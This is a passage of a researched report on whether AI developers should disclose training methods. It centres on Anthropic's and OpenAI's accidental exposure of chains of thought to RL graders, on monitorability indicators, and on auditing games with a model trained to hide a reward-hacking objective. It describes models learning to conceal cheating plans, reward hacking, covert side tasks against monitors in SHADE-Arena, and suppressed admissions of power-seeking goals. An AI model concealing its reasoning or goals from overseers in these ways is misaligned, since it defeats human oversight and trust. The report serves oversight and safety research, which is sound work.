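# Disclosing AI training methods to outsiders, and the conflict with security, non-proliferation and trade secrecy

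## What training methods are, who might see them and why they are withheld

A training method is the combination of algorithms, choice of data, rewards, settings and order of steps that a developer uses to make an AI model. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, training produces a file of many billions of numbers called weights, which together with the code that runs them are the working model. Nobody can yet predict from the weights how the model will behave in every situation, so anyone judging its safety has to test its behaviour and, if the developer allows it, ask how the developer trained it. The training matters because two models can pass the same test for different reasons, since one may have learned to avoid a forbidden action and the other to hide it from whatever was scoring it.

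Developers of the leading models keep most of this information private, arguing that a published method could help thieves, hostile states and competitors. People disagree about which details carry that risk and who could safely receive them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) divides the question into what information developers should disclose and to whom.

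### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text (web pages, licensed archives, its own users' conversations, commissioned writing and text generated by other models), filters it and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its error on that token is −log p. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the average error, which engineers call the loss.

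Pretraining produces lists of data sources, filtering code, a settings file, a log of the loss, saved copies of the weights, records of the computing power used and the results of trial runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used smaller models, trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power, to predict GPT-4's final loss before its training had finished. The company fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the smaller models' losses, where C is the computing power, a and b are constants, and c is the loss that remains however much computing power is used. Records of such trials show which ideas worked and which failed, so a competitor might value them as much as the final settings.

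A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller collection of good responses. The records of this stage are the examples and the instructions given to the people who wrote them. If the developer used another model's outputs as examples, which is called distillation, the records also include that model's name.

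The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code or, for an essay, a second language model with a written marking scheme. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, the scores are based on people's judgements of the model's answers. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, and the developer has to decide whether the grader receives that text or only the result. RL leaves behind the tasks and simulated environments, the grader's code or instructions, the scores, the transcripts, and the configuration that determined which part of each transcript went to the grader.

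RL has become a larger part of training. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam results seemed to stem mainly from pretraining, since the model scored about equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after RL. In late 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) described RL as a source of training data that draws attention away from web text. An account of pretraining alone now leaves out much of what a safety reviewer would want to know.

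### Four kinds of information

The least revealing kind of information about training is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the graders saw the chain of thought. Knowing this doesn't help anyone build a model, but it affects how far people can trust the model's written reasoning. Bommasani and colleagues cite research from OpenAI suggesting that models may learn to obscure their intentions when the developer monitors their chains of thought during training. If a grader marks down attempts that openly plan to cheat, the model can earn a better score by cheating without mentioning it. Monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, therefore depends partly on whether the graders saw it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed errors that let graders see the chain of thought, which the next section covers.

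A general description of a training method names the stages and techniques but not the settings. The GPT-4 Technical Report, for example, describes a Transformer (the standard network design) pretrained on public and licensed data to predict the next token, then adjusted with human feedback. A specialist in 2023 would have guessed this without reading the report.

A training recipe describes the work completely enough for a skilled team to repeat it. IBM's documentation of its Granite 3.3 model comes close to that standard. Wan and colleagues score developers each year on 100 points of disclosure, 34 of which concern how the developer built the model. IBM satisfied all 34, which include describing its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

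The materials themselves are the data, training environments, code and weights. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Such releases are rare, and none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla compared included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

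These kinds have no simple ranking by danger. Someone who obtains the weights can run and modify the model immediately without knowing how it was made, whereas someone who obtains the recipe still needs chips, money and staff, but can then improve on the result. Checking a claim can also require far more information than making it. A developer can state in one sentence that its graders never received chains of thought, but a sceptic would need to see grader configurations and transcripts, which count as materials.

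### The possible recipients

Publication reaches everyone and is irreversible. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless think policy should often favour it, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify technological harms. According to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), copyright holders could use information about training data to verify whether developers respect their wishes, and privacy watchdogs could use it to assess whether a model learned from sensitive material.

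Independent researchers could do more with code and data than with descriptions. Developers release most models without the training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or examine training methods, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which reports on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. With the data, researchers could also check whether a model had been trained on the test questions, in which case a high score means little. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed the overlap between test questions and training data.

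If a developer disclosed its training methods, rivals could copy a technique or skip an experiment that had already failed. They could also check their own systems for the mistakes it disclosed, a safety benefit that secrecy prevents.

Regulators could use the same information to write better rules and to aim enforcement at the developers whose conduct warrants it. Security agencies could compare a developer's defences with what they know of foreign espionage, estimate how quickly another state could reproduce a method, and use the method themselves. Transformer's opinion piece *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that when a company learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, it must tell biosecurity experts and government officials immediately.

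The last group is external evaluators and auditors who work under an agreement with the developer. They can examine logs that the developer would never publish and then make only their conclusions public. This arrangement depends on their independence. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though developers give it access to models and free usage. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access close to an employee's.

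Developers can also sort information by audience in advance. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (March 2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed making some findings public, sharing some only with trusted networks of experts, and keeping some private. The proposal concerns tests of whether models could assist biological attacks, but its tiers are not specific to biology, and a developer could sort facts about training in the same way.

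### Security, proliferation and competition

Developers give several reasons for secrecy, and they often run them together.

Disclosing training methods poses two security risks. A description of how a developer trained its safeguards may show an attacker where they are weak, and a recipient who stores confidential material becomes a target for theft. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available models and had later systematically probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR acknowledges that transparency sometimes trades off against security and that laboratories need not share everything about their models.

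Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. It can happen without a security breach if a developer discloses algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished techniques that make training cheaper or models more capable. If a technique cuts the cost of training tenfold, publishing it puts the same capability within reach of groups with a tenth of the budget, including groups that would remove every safeguard.

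Companies withhold training methods for commercial reasons, including competition. A method can be a trade secret, meaning information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may treat their computing infrastructure this way, as an advantage over competitors. They add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from listing their training data, though developers seldom give this reason publicly. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Blankvoort and colleagues likewise attribute the growing secrecy to competitive advantage and to avoiding liability, which is not a security or proliferation concern.

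DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta disclosed little about their training data, but fear of proliferation cannot have been their main reason. All three released the weights of the flagship models that Wan and colleagues scored, so anyone could download, run and alter them. A developer chiefly afraid of proliferation would have withheld the weights and might have been willing to name its data sources.

### From the GPT-4 report to the Transparency Index

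OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023, when it published the GPT-4 report without giving the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" but did not say which reason applied to which details. The report's chart of predicted and actual performance shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the prediction method worked but not how much compute the model took. OpenAI planned to give further technical details to third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

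In October 2023, researchers at Stanford launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Rishi Bommasani, who helped create it, warned in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that companies were becoming less transparent. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in the December 2025 edition.

The fall partly reflects harder questions, as Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025.

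Scores on training information are low regardless of the trend. The table shows the percentage of available points that selected developers earned in 2025 and the average for all thirteen developers.

| Developer (model) | How it acquired data | Properties of the data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer (Palmyra X5) | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 17% | 20% | 44% |
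| Meta (Llama 4) | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Average of all thirteen | 31% | 15% | 26% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points on how they built their models. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide spread that disclosure is largely a company's own choice. That is a reasonable but limited conclusion, because IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, and their methods may be less valuable to a rival than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The Index is also a crude measure for safety purposes. The 34 points include water consumption and the organisation chart, but none directly covers what the graders received during RL.

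### What developers could disclose at little cost

A list of questions can target information more precisely than a score. METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, published on 27 June 2025, sets out areas for transparency about risk and specific technical questions that a developer could answer. A developer can often answer a technical question, such as the one about graders and chains of thought, without revealing the details of the training method.

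The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, came out ten days earlier and examined which of the supposed trade-offs are real. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with security, trade secrets and other interests, but they argue that the industry "is not at the Pareto frontier", the point beyond which gaining more of one good requires giving up some of another. Companies could therefore disclose more today with almost no loss to anything else. Much of the information already exists inside the companies for their own use.

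On security, they say developers can publish general details about risks, especially risks already demonstrated in other models, but should disclose a specific vulnerability only after warning those who can fix it. On trade secrets, they say developers can publish what competitors already know with little commercial loss, and can give more sensitive material to the government, assuming the government keeps it secure.

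This argument is persuasive for yes-or-no facts and general descriptions. It is weaker for recipes, partly because an outsider cannot easily tell what a developer's competitors already know. Bommasani and colleagues also do not list proliferation as a separate interest. Under their scheme, a government could receive a technique that no competitor has found and that would make a dangerous capability cheap to develop, but only if that government can guard the technique at least as well as the developer does.

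## Chains of thought exposed to graders at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that parts of their training had put pressure on their models' chains of thought or exposed those chains of thought to graders. They named affected models and, for the 2026 errors, gave the approximate share of training involved. The disclosures changed how much outsiders could infer from the models' written reasoning. An outside group that reviewed OpenAI's case found that the conclusion depended partly on a number the company considered too sensitive to publish.

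### Why scoring a chain of thought weakens it as evidence

RL makes everything a model wrote in a high-scoring attempt more likely, including its reasoning. When the grader reads only the result, a line of reasoning becomes more common because it tends to accompany good results. A grader that also reads the reasoning can raise or lower the score based on how the reasoning is worded, so marking down openly stated plans to cheat can teach the model to leave them out.

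Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, but plans to detect the tests and print the expected answers instead. If the grader can't recognise the trick from the code alone, the model may find it easier to learn to omit the plan from its reasoning than to repair the program. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this kind of training pressure the most empirically documented cause of obfuscation, meaning reasoning text that conceals what the model is doing.

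As a hypothetical example, suppose a model that intends to cheat admits it in 90% of its chains of thought, and an honest model never writes such an admission. The honest model is then ten times as likely as the cheating one to produce a chain of thought with no admission (100% against 10%). If training cuts the cheating model's admissions to 10%, the ratio falls to about 1.1 (100% against 90%), and the absence of an admission is almost no evidence of honesty. The text could be identical in both cases, so an overseer can't tell which ratio applies without knowing how the developer trained the model.

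Chains of thought were imperfect evidence even before these errors. In its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence that any leading model would give a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. Chains of thought are still useful, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring them as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives two reasons why this works: current models are built so that they have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they struggle to suppress information even when told to.

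After training on its chain of thought, a model probably still needs to write out hard reasoning. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, expect the training mostly to change what a model writes when it doesn't need the text (*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*). The information most at risk is therefore short and simple, such as a stated goal or a guess that the current task is a test. Safety reviewers would especially like to see this kind of information.

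### Claude Opus 4 and the silence of other developers

The earliest of these cases involved an unclear policy more than a technical fault. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic gave METR drafts of a report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work or that of others. METR sent back a list of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, including that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning in its chain of thought about deception, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task) or other misaligned behaviour.

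Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that it might not have been, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

In the published version, Anthropic (2025) wrote that its training had applied some pressure that probably discouraged Opus 4 and the earlier Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure. It attributed the confusion to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only when METR asked about them. It wrote that it had moved away from the practice for the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely somewhat more on their reasoning in future. Anthropic gave METR further details that it did not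 publish.

The exposure mattered to one argument in the report. Anthropic had observed that Opus 4's mentions of reward hacking fell at the same rate as the reward hacks it found in the model's code. Anthropic argued that a model learning to conceal its hacks would have stopped mentioning them faster than it stopped committing them. METR replied that nobody knows what relative rates to expect from such a model, and that the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning was a reason to take the possibility of concealment more seriously. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

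Most developers had published nothing on the subject. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, complained that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did not say whether they trained against chains of thought, while OpenAI claimed not to train against them. He argued that companies should face some criticism for withholding this information, because otherwise only those that disclosed unflattering facts would be criticized. He suggested that a company worried about its intellectual property could inform an independent body such as METR, which could then publish its own conclusion.

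Anthropic addressed the matter in the system card for Haiku 4.5. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. The card for its next model, Opus 4.5, at first had no equivalent statement. On 5 December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph clarifying that, as before, it had not trained on the model's chain of thought. This single paragraph answered the complaint, but readers could not check whether it was true.

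### Two technical errors at Anthropic

By early 2026 Anthropic intended to keep chains of thought away from its graders, but it twice failed to do so. It disclosed the smaller failure in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. A technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research considers it plausible that even this affected the model's behaviour, because the last part of training can have a disproportionate influence.

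Anthropic disclosed the larger error in April, in the Mythos Preview risk update. It reported that the code that calculates rewards had access to chains of thought in about 8% of RL episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at a task). In some cases a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response, had also received them as input. The error was confined to tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well as Mythos Preview.

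Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thought some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets was plausible, and reported several relevant tests:

- It replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. This is evidence against a hidden code in the exact wording, at least in mathematics.
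- In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model attempts a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the cases in which it wrote a long chain of thought. Earlier models had succeeded in about 0%.
- An investigator model tried to extract a secret password over long conversations. No recent Claude model could keep the password reliably, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6.

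From these and other results, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview might be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling what it wrote, but that the ability remained low. These tests measure the finished model, so they can't isolate the effect of the error. Mythos Preview was generally more capable than its predecessors, which could by itself explain the rise in SHADE-Arena. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 doesn't help much, because Anthropic trained both models with the same error. The cleanest comparison would be with a copy of Mythos Preview trained without the error.

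The disclosure also shows that a company can publish safety-relevant facts without revealing the training methods behind them. Anthropic published the share of episodes affected, the kinds of task and the names of the other affected models, but redacted part of the same passage "for intellectual property protection". Competitors learned that Anthropic trains models to use computers and do office work, which was already obvious from its products.

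Redwood Research praised Anthropic for reporting the errors but criticised the processes that had allowed them. It speculated that many teams had been building training environments separately, with nobody responsible for checking that all of them hid the chain of thought. It thought that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error and taken a few person-hours. Redwood worried more about later systems, because a developer might rely on safety tests without noticing that a similar mistake had invalidated them. It acknowledged that Anthropic did not rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring when arguing that Mythos Preview was safe, and that the company probably took more care over the parts of its safety plan that it considered central.

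In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own chains of thought free of such pressure. It cited how frankly OpenAI's o3 model described its intention to misbehave, and reports that staff were working hard on the problem. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 Thinking, which turned out to be one of the affected models. Redwood's staff follow this subject more closely than almost anyone outside the companies, but they could not tell from the available models and private conversations that graders had been reading the reasoning.

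### OpenAI's disclosure in May 2026

OpenAI found its errors by building a system that automatically detects when training exposes chains of thought to a grader, then running it on past training runs. In some RL runs for recent models, language-model graders had received the reasoning along with the rest of the transcript. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts, like Anthropic's episodes). The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

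OpenAI sent Redwood a draft of its analysis about a week before publishing it in May 2026. Redwood responded with *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage, and offered two main lines of evidence.

OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the chain of thought. Graders can disagree for trivial reasons, so OpenAI also compared graders that had no access but received slightly different instructions. Access to the chain of thought made no more measurable difference than the change in instructions.

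OpenAI also tracked each model's monitorability score through the affected stages of training and found that it stayed fairly constant. The score comes from tests that OpenAI introduced in December 2025 to measure how well a monitor can detect particular properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was again unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) had released most of the test datasets and the code for the score in April 2026, so outsiders can examine how the measurement works. To reproduce OpenAI's results, they would also need the models' raw chains of thought.

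A third body of evidence came from experiments in which OpenAI deliberately graded chains of thought and looked for changes in them, such as a more confident tone. The properties it examined did not change under various amounts of RL. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to pressure from this grading than the training of any affected model OpenAI had released.

This comparison gives readers some idea of the scale of the error without revealing how much RL the company does. A chart in the GPT-4 report similarly showed computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's total.

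### What the evidence left open

The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. Learning that graders had seen the chains of thought would have raised his estimate of the risk of deploying the affected models, but he judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of that increase. In particular, the evidence ruled out a large and easily measured effect on monitorability, which had been a reasonable fear beforehand.

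The remaining possibility is that the effect is too weak for OpenAI's comparisons to detect but strong enough to change what the model writes over a very long training run. In a scenario described by Redwood Research, the model mentions in 0.1% of the affected trajectories that it has misaligned, power-seeking goals. The grader gives those trajectories lower scores and otherwise ignores the reasoning. By the end of training, the model has learned not to mention the goals, but its monitorability score is unchanged because the rest of its chain of thought is the same.

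OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have known from their own monitoring that no such statements occurred at that rate. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the error had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning.

Even in this scenario, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to do something damaging, because the model would need to think about how to do it. But developers would lose an early sign that the model had bad goals. They might then train a successor on the model's outputs and pass those goals on.

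### The bound on affected training

To judge whether a weak effect could have mattered, the reviewer estimated how much training it could have influenced. The estimate is the product of the share of attempts that the affected grader scored (f), the share of those attempts where seeing the chain of thought changed the score (q), and the total RL in tokens (T).

affected training = f × q × T

OpenAI published an f of 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It is unclear whether this is a share of all the model's RL or only of one portion, and the reviewer cautiously assumed the former.

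Nobody outside OpenAI has a measured value for q. The reviewer reasoned that two graders with no access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ. OpenAI's comparison could then miss disagreements caused by access in a further 1% of cases. He therefore used q = 0.01 as an upper bound. He also assumed that each disagreement moved the score from maximum to minimum, which overstates the likely effect.

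The share of RL influenced is then at most

0.015 × 0.01 = 0.00015, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

For T, the reviewer guessed ten trillion tokens, or 10¹³. The result is

1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 10¹³ = 1.5 × 10⁹,

which is 1.5 billion tokens.

The main text of the review contains a slip. In the scenario about power-seeking goals, q is 0.1% rather than 1%, and the review gives the product of 1.5% and 0.1% as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The correct calculation is

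0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

The scenario therefore involves about one attempt in 67,000, a tenth of the rate the printed figure implies. With the same guess for T, it would affect 150 million tokens. The upper bound of 1.5 billion doesn't change, because the reviewer correctly calculated it separately, with q at 1%.

The slip weakens one step of the argument. The reviewer thought it plausible that OpenAI does so much RL that even a fraction 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of it exceeds the amount used in almost all published research on how quickly RL damages monitorability. That comparison uses the upper bound, and it may not hold for the scenario, which involves a tenth as much training.

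A further assumption is that the effect of training grows linearly with the amount of training. In the simplest form of RL, each adjustment to the model is proportional to how far the score is from the average. If the chain of thought accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in scores, training on N attempts should change the chain of thought about as much as training on N/10,000 attempts in which it accounted for all the variation. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against this assumption, but noted that teams at the leading companies probably understand it much better.

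T is the least certain number in the calculation. OpenAI knows its value but left it out of the analysis because the scale of its RL is commercially sensitive. The reviewer called this the most important fact the company had not stated about the situation. If T were a hundredth of his guess, the upper bound would fall to 15 million tokens, and published experiments would be a much better guide to what happened.

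Knowing T would not settle the question, because different properties of a chain of thought may respond to pressure at different speeds. OpenAI's experiments concerned properties such as expressed confidence, whereas the reviewer was worried about rare admissions of bad goals. He suggested repeating the experiments with properties closer to such admissions. He also asked for the average difference between the scores of graders with and without access to the chain of thought, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This ratio would replace the guess about q with a measurement, without revealing anything about the scale of OpenAI's training. Both requests seem easier for a company to grant than a request to publish T.

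### How far the conclusion depended on trust

The reviewer struggled to evaluate key claims in OpenAI's first draft because it lacked crucial information. After he raised this, OpenAI's staff edited the analysis to answer all of his most important questions. The review therefore also benefited people who read only the final version of OpenAI's analysis.

The reviewer's verdict depended on how he treated the remaining gaps. The analysis looked very reasonable if he assumed that the missing facts favoured OpenAI, and somewhat worse if he disregarded claims for which the company gave no evidence. If he assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to persuade readers, he found the analysis "absolutely not convincing". A sceptical outsider would need more information than the company had shared.

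Redwood Research also cautioned against focusing too much on this kind of error, since ordinary training can have similar effects. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model can inherit their habits of concealment. RL that scores only the final output can also change the chain of thought, because a model that learns to make its answers look acceptable may start to do the same with its reasoning. Both effects could plausibly matter more than grading 1.5% of trajectories.

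Greenblatt holds a similar view of Anthropic. He suspects that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible, though not mainly through the accidental errors. Claude models sometimes reason in their answers and don't distinguish strongly between an answer and the chain of thought, so training that shapes the answers also affects the chain of thought.

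According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of previous Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of these transcripts had also passed through filters that could read the chain of thought. A developer could therefore state truthfully that no RL grader had seen a model's reasoning and still omit an important influence on that reasoning. A more useful statement would also include the source of the fine-tuning examples and how the developer selected them.

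### Measuring monitorability instead

If so many parts of training can affect the chain of thought, a developer might do better to report how monitorable the finished model is. The Frontier Model Forum endorsed measuring monitorability in general terms in January 2026. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends developing standards for measuring monitorability and making it a key metric in decisions about development and deployment.

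Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest made a more specific proposal at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their paper, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, asked developers to give third parties access to chains of thought and to report four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. Davies and Theo Bearman later revised it to cover disclosures up to mid-October 2026. They added a fifth indicator, which covers third-party access and details of the model's architecture. They also audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and gave all three the same marks.

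| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Disclosure by all three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the text | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
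| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that the monitoring system misses | Partial |
| Uplift | The improvement in monitoring from reading the chain of thought as well as watching actions | Full |

Testers need several ways to check faithfulness because a chain of thought can mislead in different ways. To find out whether a model generates a justification after it has already reached an answer, they can plant a hint in the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions using it. They can alter or remove parts of the reasoning to see whether the model depended on them. They can also paraphrase the text, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and check whether performance falls.

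Davies and Bearman chose these measures from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on informativeness, technological readiness, external verifiability, ease of collection and the likelihood that companies would agree. One candidate was optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, the subject of the disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI. It scored 5 for informativeness but 1 for verifiability, and its total was 12 out of 25, compared with 22 for third-party access. They described it as highly sensitive and left it out. They warn that they did not define the middle of the scale, so small differences between scores mean little.

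Indicators have advantages over descriptions of training. They can show a decline whatever its cause, including causes the developer has not noticed. A qualified outsider with access to the chains of thought can repeat the tests without the developer revealing how it trained the model. Davies and Bearman recommend comparing faithfulness before and after the later stages of training, which would show the effect of those stages without describing them.

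In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", and released it anyway. Press reports attributed the decrease to an architecture that lets the model do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this explanation. Outsiders therefore knew that monitorability had fallen but had to rely on the press for a possible cause. The remedy depends on the cause, because a company can correct a grading error and train again, whereas a problem with the architecture may require a different design.

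Davies and Bearman's revision shows the same difficulty. They added architecture because a model might keep producing a readable chain of thought while doing more of its thinking elsewhere, which could give overseers a false sense of security. But architecture is part of how a developer makes a model, and they rated the likelihood that companies would agree to disclose it at only 2 out of 5. In a related proposal in September 2026, Redwood Research asked companies to publish enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge how much reasoning could bypass the text. Anthropic has said that it would generally seek to share such information with external evaluators when it is highly relevant to risk, but that sharing it carries a high risk of inadvertent leaks.

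Indicators also perform poorly in the case that worried the Redwood reviewer. If a model would mention a bad goal in 0.1% of its chains of thought, a test with 500 transcripts has about a 39% chance of containing at least one example (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Finding none would be weak evidence about whether training had suppressed such mentions. Someone who knew that graders had read the reasoning on office tasks could at least test many more transcripts of that kind.

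For these reasons, indicators can replace much of a training recipe in a safety assessment, but not the basic facts about what the graders saw. Davies and Bearman expect developers to be much less willing to disclose causes than results, because causes involve commercially sensitive details of training. OpenAI's refusal to publish the scale of its RL fits that prediction, but the companies' willingness to report how often graders had seen the chain of thought (in 8%, fewer than 0.01% and 1.5% of cases) fits it less well.

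## An auditing experiment with and without the training data

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an experiment directly relevant to what auditors gain from information about training. The researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to work out what the objective was. This kind of exercise is called an auditing game. The organisers plant the problem themselves, so they can check whether the auditors have found it.

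The objective was a form of reward hacking. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) explain that the concealment mattered because a model that freely confesses is a poor stand-in for one that hides its aims. They report that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded. The team that failed had only an API, an interface for sending text to a model and receiving its answers.

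### How much four teams can show

The result suggests that auditors need more than an API, but four teams are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed. Assuming each team had the same independent chance of success, three successes out of four give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for that chance. The comparison between kinds of access is even weaker, because if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the API team.

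Adding more teams would narrow that range, but only for this model. The researchers had planted its objective, so there was something to find, and some of the training data pointed to it. An auditor of a commercial model can't assume either. The teams also weren't given a model with nothing to find, so the game couldn't measure how often the same methods would raise a false alarm.

Human auditors can't play the game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company reran the game in July 2025 with AI agents as the auditors. Each agent could chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which look for recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity. In one run, an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water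 too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The model and the available information were the same in both cases, so the success rate depends on how the auditor works as well as on what it can access. Anthropic found that both the training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning the auditing game. It cautioned that it had developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, and that they sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't.

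### Training data without the weights

Neither version of the game fully separates the value of the training data from the value of the weights, because the API team lacked both and Anthropic's agents benefited from both. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) came closer, since its auditor never had the weights.

Egler and her co-authors studied services that let customers fine-tune a developer's model on their own examples. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, had to judge whether a customer's data had made the model harmful. It audited eight harmful models and five benign ones, 20 times each with each set of tools, and gave a risk score from 0 to 10 at the end of every audit.

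The table gives two measures of success. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other is the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of benign models.

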